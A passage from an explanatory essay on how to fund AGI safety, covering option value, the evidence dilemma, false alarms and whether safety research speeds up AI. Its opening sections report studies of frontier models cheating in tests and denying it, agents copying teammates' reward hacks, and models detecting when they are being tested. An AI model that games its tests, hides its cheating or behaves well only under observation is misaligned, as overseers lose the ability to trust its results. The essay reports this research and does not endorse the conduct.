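Other tests are less encouraging. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models in a British government institute's cybersecurity tests had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The two results are compatible, because a model that cheats in one run out of 125 still counts as having cheated, and because the tests used different tasks and models. Cheating is also hard to count, since people and AI judges both miss some of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes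 in coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The effect carried over to a fresh task, on which 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

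This affects how to read Gray Swan's table. If each of 100 agents independently has a 0.8 percent chance of cheating, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one of them will, and the others may then copy it. Companies already run agents in large teams. A safety result for one agent can therefore fail to hold for a hundred copies of it, even if the technology hasn't changed.

### What each preparation assumes about AGI

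AGI could resemble today's models in some ways and differ in others, and different preparations depend on different similarities. For example, AGI might have a new internal structure but learn from rewards as present models do, or it might have a similar structure but learn in another way.

| Preparation | What AGI would have to share with today's models |
|---|---|
| Interpreting neurons | A similar internal structure |
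| Finding training methods that don't reward cheating | Learning from rewards that imperfect graders assign |
| Monitoring an agent's written reasoning | Reasoning in words that people can follow |
| Halting AI by limiting large training runs | A need for a great deal of computing power |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Letting testers set it tasks and observe the results |
| Incident reporting, outside audits, cyber defence | Almost nothing |

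Interpretability research depends most on AGI resembling today's models. The results about neurons concern one part of one kind of network, and researchers are still finding out how well they apply to larger networks of the same kind. Work on training is somewhat more likely to carry over. Any system that learns by trial and error from a flawed measure of success can be rewarded for exploiting the flaws, whether or not it is a language model, so the general problem would probably remain in a system with a different design, even if particular solutions no longer worked.

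Research on testing is even more likely to help with AGI, provided that people reuse the methods and not the old scores. Efroni's tasks, which contain planted loopholes, would work for any agent that can use a computer. But the method would fail if an AGI recognised a test and behaved well only for the testers.

To enforce a halt, governments would probably have to restrict the huge collections of chips that companies now use for training. If someone discovered a way to build AGI with a few hundred chips, the restriction wouldn't prevent it. Bouchard expects AGI to need a fundamental discovery, so on her view, relying on this kind of halt is also a gamble that AGI will be built with present methods.

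If a project's value depends heavily on AGI resembling today's models, that is a reason to spend less on it, though not always a reason to spend nothing. Suppose a donor gives a 10 percent chance that AGI will have neurons like those in present models, a 10 percent chance that the findings would then hold at that scale, and a 10 percent chance that they would then prevent a disaster that nothing else would. Multiplied together, these give the project a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster. In the earlier comparison with a malaria charity, a $100 million programme needed a chance of only 1 in 4,000, so it would pass easily if it had no chance of backfiring. A $10 billion programme needed 1 in 40, so it would fall short by a factor of 25.

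## Whether to prepare now or wait, and whether preparing can do harm

A donor who turns down a $10 billion research programme today can keep the money and fund a better one when researchers know more about AGI. Bouchard thinks donors should mostly wait. She argues in *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* that the money may be "millions of times" more cost-effective later if AGI is decades away. She has also suggested that in five, ten or fifteen years, people might learn more from a single $1 million grant than they would from spending the whole fortune of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, today.

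People who want to prepare now fear that the knowledge will come too late. A few philosophers go further than Bouchard and argue that making AI safer could do harm whether people do it now or later.

### How much more the money would do later

The argument for waiting depends mostly on how much more good money will do later. If it will do a million times as much good, the donor should wait even if there is a 99.9 percent chance that AGI arrives first and makes the savings useless, because the remaining 0.1 percent chance still makes waiting 1,000 times as good as spending now. If it will do only twice as much good, the donor should wait only if the chance of AGI arriving first is below 50 percent.

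Bouchard gets her multiplier from the history of the atomic bomb, which nobody in the 1890s could have made safer, and she applies it only to a future in which AGI is decades away. If AGI arrives within five years, savings meant for the 2040s will come too late to help, and research on present models will be most useful. A donor who is unsure of the date can't use the same multiplier for both futures.

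Money is also easier to save than expertise. A donor who starts spending in 2040 will need experienced researchers, and there will be fewer if nobody has paid for research in the meantime. AI companies will train some, but a donor who relies on this lets the companies decide what researchers study.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, or loosely option value, which is the value of what people learn by putting off a decision they can't reverse. In the usual example, the owner of a forest can leave it standing this year and clear it next year, but can't clear it this year and have it back next year. An owner who expects to find out what the forest is worth therefore has a reason to leave it standing for now.

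Both sides of the AGI debate can use this idea, because neither money spent on a useless programme nor lives lost in a disaster can be recovered. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point about global warming, where the costs of acting and the warming itself may both be irreversible.

To see when waiting is better, suppose a government is deciding whether to require safeguards for a new kind of AI. The safeguards cost 10. There is a 20 percent chance that the AI is dangerous. If it is, and there are no safeguards, it does damage that costs 15 to repair in the first year and 100 in the second, when far more people use it. The government can act now or decide in a year. The table gives the expected cost of each choice in three versions of this example.

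| What happens in the first year | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government learns whether the AI is dangerous, and any damage is repairable | 10 | 0.2 × (15 + 10) = 5 | Wait |
| The government learns the same thing, but any damage is permanent and amounts to 100 | 10 | 0.2 × (100 + 10) = 22 | Act now |
| The government learns nothing, and any damage is repairable | 10 | (0.2 × 15) + 10 = 13 | Act now |

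When the damage is repairable and the answer comes in time, the government pays for safeguards only if it needs them. Waiting lowers its expected spending from 10 to 5, so the option value is 5. If the government has learned nothing after a year, going without safeguards would still cost an expected 20, so it buys them anyway and has risked a year of damage for no benefit.

Waiting can be better than acting at once even when the damage would be permanent. If p is the chance of danger, C the cost of the safeguards and D the first year's damage, waiting is better as long as p(D + C) is less than C. If the safeguards cost 10, the government should wait when the first year's damage would be below 40 at a 20 percent chance of danger, or below 990 at a 1 percent chance. Human extinction would exceed nearly any such limit, so for AGI the chance that the disaster happens during the wait matters most.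 Bouchard puts that chance close to zero for the next ten years, which is why waiting looks so good to her.

The example also makes learning look free. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that information rarely arrives by itself and that people should pay for it when it is worth more than it costs. In the first version of the example, the government should be willing to pay up to 5, half the price of the safeguards, for research that would give it the answer within the year. Anyone who recommends waiting for better knowledge therefore has a reason to fund the research that produces it. Bouchard accepts this, so she wants some spending now, but "low millions" may be far less than the knowledge is worth.

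Some things can be learned only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill before it knows whether there is oil under the seabed, and Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some drilling. They think environmental harms are usually different, since biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. AI falls somewhere in between, because researchers can test a model without releasing it, but somebody has to build it first. Developers who say they must build powerful AI to learn how to make it safe are in the oil company's position, and should build no more than they need to learn this.

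### The evidence dilemma

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which doesn't recommend any particular policy.

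Rules based on computing power show the danger of acting early. Some governments impose extra duties on the developers of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than lawmakers expected.

Waiting has its own problems, because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, much faster than governments can pass major laws. The evidence may not improve during the wait. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often detected that they were being tested. Companies also keep much of what they know private, and have more capable systems than the ones outsiders can study. A government that waits may therefore learn too little to justify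 the delay.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations described the same dilemma in July 2026, saying that by the time the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act ...". Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the panel, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Governments can make the dilemma less severe by adopting rules that produce evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have started to introduce such measures, including safety tests, disclosure requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Companies can also make "if-then" commitments, in which they decide in advance what they will do if a test reveals a dangerous ability. This saves time once there is evidence, though someone still has to make sure the company keeps its promise.

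### Early warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a study of past hazards. The first, from 2001, described 14 cases in which people had early warnings and did nothing, and the second adds others, such as lead in petrol and second-hand smoke. The agency drew twelve lessons from the first volume. One is to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern, to avoid "paralysis by analysis". Another is to pay for long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

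These cases show that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but not how often early warnings are right. The editors chose most of the topics with the help of advisers, and they chose mainly hazards that turned out to be real. To find out how reliable warnings are, someone would have to collect all the warnings from a given period, including forgotten ones. The agency also picked authors who had already studied their subjects extensively, some of whom had been closely involved in the events, so they were well informed but not necessarily impartial.

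While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. The second volume therefore includes a review of false alarms. For that review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of authors. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk didn't exist.

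Only four of the 88 cases met this definition. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the science was still unsettled for another third. The rest fell outside the definition for other reasons.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Scientists had not settled the question | Long-term use of mobile phones |
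| Regulators never acted | The supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| There were other reasons for the precaution | The halt in building American nuclear plants, which also had to do with cost and waste |
| Removing one risk would have created another | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| Genuine false alarm | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize |

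Four of the 88 cases, or about 5 percent, were false alarms. The list contains only cases that critics had already complained about, so this figure doesn't directly measure how often government precautions in general prove unnecessary. The strict definition of a false alarm also keeps the figure low, since an unsettled case can't count as one however weak the evidence of danger is. If only the four false alarms and the roughly 29 real risks are counted, about 12 percent were false alarms.

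The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox also disputed the classification. The results had first appeared in a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that the article had called some risks "real" without evidence of actual harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious estimates as the true values. Tickner was hardly neutral, since he had taken part in the Wingspread meeting. The review shows that many popular stories about needless precaution are wrong or unproven, but it is weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

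It also doesn't measure how much harm precautions do. A government can make things worse by responding badly to a real risk, and that wouldn't count as a false alarm. Critics of the nuclear halt, for instance, complain that it left the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. Finding only four false alarms is therefore little reassurance to someone who worries that preparing for AGI will backfire.

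### The swine flu vaccine

Swine flu is the most useful of the four false alarms for thinking about AGI. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people got the vaccine and some people died as a result.

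The decision may still have been reasonable. A new strain had never before appeared without causing a major epidemic, and the flu pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $7 billion. The government set aside $135 million for the vaccine. If vaccination would have prevented half of a similar economic loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 4 percent.

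One member of the advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept vaccination possible while avoiding the deaths the programme caused. Other members feared that the vaccine would then reach people too late. They had some reason to, because the 1957 epidemic had come earlier than expected, when doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses.

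Governments face a similar choice with AI. Without yet restricting anyone, they can train staff, draft emergency powers and work out how to shut down a dangerous system. Like a stored vaccine, these preparations will help only if governments can use them fast enough.

### A climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety measures may be dangerous in themselves, beyond the risk discussed so far that they come too early or too late. They imagine a climber four feet above the ground who is certain to fall sooner or later. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher and die when she falls instead of breaking a few bones, so it is better to refuse.

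Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure sooner or later.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. If people make AI safer, they should expect it to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers define a "failure" as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They present the argument as a puzzle, because seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that seems wrong, and they discuss three kinds of reply.

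Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is extremely hard to achieve, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if AI helped people improve its safety as fast as it became more dangerous, the danger would sometimes be ahead of safety.

These are serious obstacles, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of a failure is 10 percent this year and safety research halves it every year, the chance that AI never fails is about 81 percent. If researchers can't get the yearly chance below 0.1 percent, a failure will come eventually, but at that rate it takes 1,000 years on average, so many generations would benefit from the safety measures.

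Another reply is to reduce the damage, as a net under the climber would. This challenges the second premise, because a more powerful AI might then do less harm when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues think that damage is harder to undo than to prevent, and that nobody can undo a death. They don't object to ordinary measures, such as antiviral drugs against a virus that AI might spread, unless these encourage people to develop AI faster. They also accept that handles fixed to the cliff might be a good idea, since the climber could use them to avoid falling or to slow a fall.

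The second premise may also stop being true. Once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, it isn't obvious that a later failure would be worse, and a delay would give people more years to live. The philosophers accept that their argument applies only up to the maximum possible damage, if there is one. But they doubt that extinction is the maximum, because AI could enslave and torture people.

Another group of replies concerns what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and finally a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because that attack is now on the town, but 2,000 fewer people die in total. Similarly, preventing a small AI disaster saves lives if a larger one would happen anyway.

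Cappelen and colleagues reply that the big disaster may not be certain, and that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is possible, but the effect would have to be large. If only the town benefits from the warning, letting the village die saves lives overall only if it lowers the chance of the second attack by more than about 7 percentage points (2,000 ÷ 30,000). People can also learn from much smaller failures. OpenAI changed its training and monitoring after the incidents of 2026, none of which came near 10,000 deaths. Investigating such incidents properly is a better way to get a warning than withholding safety measures and waiting for mass deaths.

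The third premise is true of some preparations and false of others. A training method that makes AI reliable enough to sell is much like the climber's chalk, because it lets developers go on to more powerful systems. Cyber defence is more like a mat at the foot of the cliff, and a halt is like keeping the climber near the ground. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore oppose some alignment research but might support a ban. The philosophers mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

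### Whether safety research speeds up AI

The best-known example of the chalk effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method and published an influential version in 2017. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 the company reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method, came out later that year and set off a rush of investment in AI.

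This is good evidence that safety research can make AI more useful and profitable, but weaker evidence that it will make AGI arrive sooner, since companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions and might soon have found another way. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, whom Cappelen and colleagues quote, says that safety and general capabilities are often, though not always, "hard to disentangle".

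Safety research can also speed up AI development without improving the technology. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more funding, and developers will build dangerous systems sooner. This could happen even if the research were useless, as long as investors believed in it.

Other safety work does little to help developers build more capable models, or makes models less capable. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which developers kept a model from learning dangerous information about biological threats by removing certain material from its training data. This makes the model slightly less capable. Tests for dangerous abilities and protection against pandemics also give developers little help.

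Research that reduces risk can be worthwhile even if it also advances AI capabilities. Suppose each extra month before AGI lets people lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a research programme lowers it by 0.5 points but brings AGI forward. The programme is worthwhile if it brings AGI forward by three months, but harmful if it does so by six. Nobody knows the real figures, but a funder can at least prefer projects that wouldn't help developers build more powerful AI.

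### What six weeks buys

If time before AGI is valuable, developers can also gain more of it by slowing down. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

The figure comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. It may be so low because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors haven't stopped training. Amodei can still be right that the delay is substantial for Anthropic itself. A company acting alone can give up a large part of its lead and gain very little time for everyone else.

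Even two or three days could matter. At the invented rate of 0.1 percentage points a month, three more days of preparation would lower the risk by 0.01 points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation. But about 60 million people die every year, so if AGI would halve the death rate, about 250,000 more people would die if it came three days later. On these assumptions, a delay of any length saves lives on balance only if each extra month of preparation lowers the risk by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

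Anthropic's six-week delay may do more good through the security and alignment work the company does in that period than through the time it gives the rest of the world. A model that is harder to steal and less likely to ignore instructions would be worth having even if no one else gained any time. Outsiders can better judge whether the work helped if Anthropic publishes what it changed and how the new model does in tests.
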